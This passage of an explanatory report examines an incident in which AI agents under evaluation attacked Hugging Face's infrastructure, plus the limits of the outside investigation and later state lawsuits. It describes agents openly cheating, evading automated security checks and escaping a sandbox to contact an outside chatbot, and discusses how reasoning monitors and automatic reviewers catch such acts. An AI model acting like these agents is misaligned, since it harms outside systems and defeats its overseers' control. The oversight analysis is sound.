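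OpenAI says its expanded monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned, but OpenAI developed the system after it knew what had happened, and the outside investigators didn't examine the claim. A page also helps only if the recipient stops the run, which the on-call staff did not do in June.

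A run on 20 September is a better test of these changes because it came after OpenAI had announced them. According to California's later complaint against OpenAI, an agent got out of its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that account is right, detection had improved a lot since July, but the response still took longer than OpenAI's plan allowed.

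Monitoring a model's reasoning also depends on the model continuing to write down what it intends. In July the agents were explicit about cheating and made little effort to hide it from people, although they often tried to avoid automated security checks. Later models may not be as open. Limits that software enforces, like the separate database that would have protected Lemkin's records, don't depend on what a model writes.

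OpenAI also tested the safeguards it had left out of the eval. With the Codex harness and system prompt that customers use, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. An automatic reviewer that checks risky tool calls before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. These preliminary results from OpenAI's own tests suggest that the harness made a large difference. They also illustrate a difficulty with capability evals, because developers who remove safeguards to find out what a model can do are running it when it is most likely to cause harm.

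### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the eval had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore did not cover the message boards in May or the renewed attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, response or planned repairs, so they could describe what the agents did but could not judge why OpenAI took so long to notice.

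Fortune (2026) pointed out how narrow the dates were. OpenAI said the period began on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the internal service that day, and ended on 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those limits are reasonable for a study of the attack itself but too narrow for a study of the warnings, for which readers have only OpenAI's account. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) adds that OpenAI's report exposes gaps in the company's monitoring and governance but leaves open what standards the industry should adopt.

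OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Their private report to the company contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30, and they paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report. This gives readers some assurance, because the investigators could have chosen not to say it.

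The investigators took no payment apart from the API credit. They acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. They also praise OpenAI for sharing so much data at a busy time and for inviting them while its own investigation was still under way.

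Fifteen states have since asked OpenAI for an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November California sued the company, alleging inadequate testing and security. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of those incidents public.

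No court has tested these allegations, and the number doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. If the number is accurate, outsiders have not been able to examine most of the incidents or how long OpenAI took to discover them. California is asking for civil penalties and an injunction. The case could also reveal records that METR and Redwood had no power to demand.
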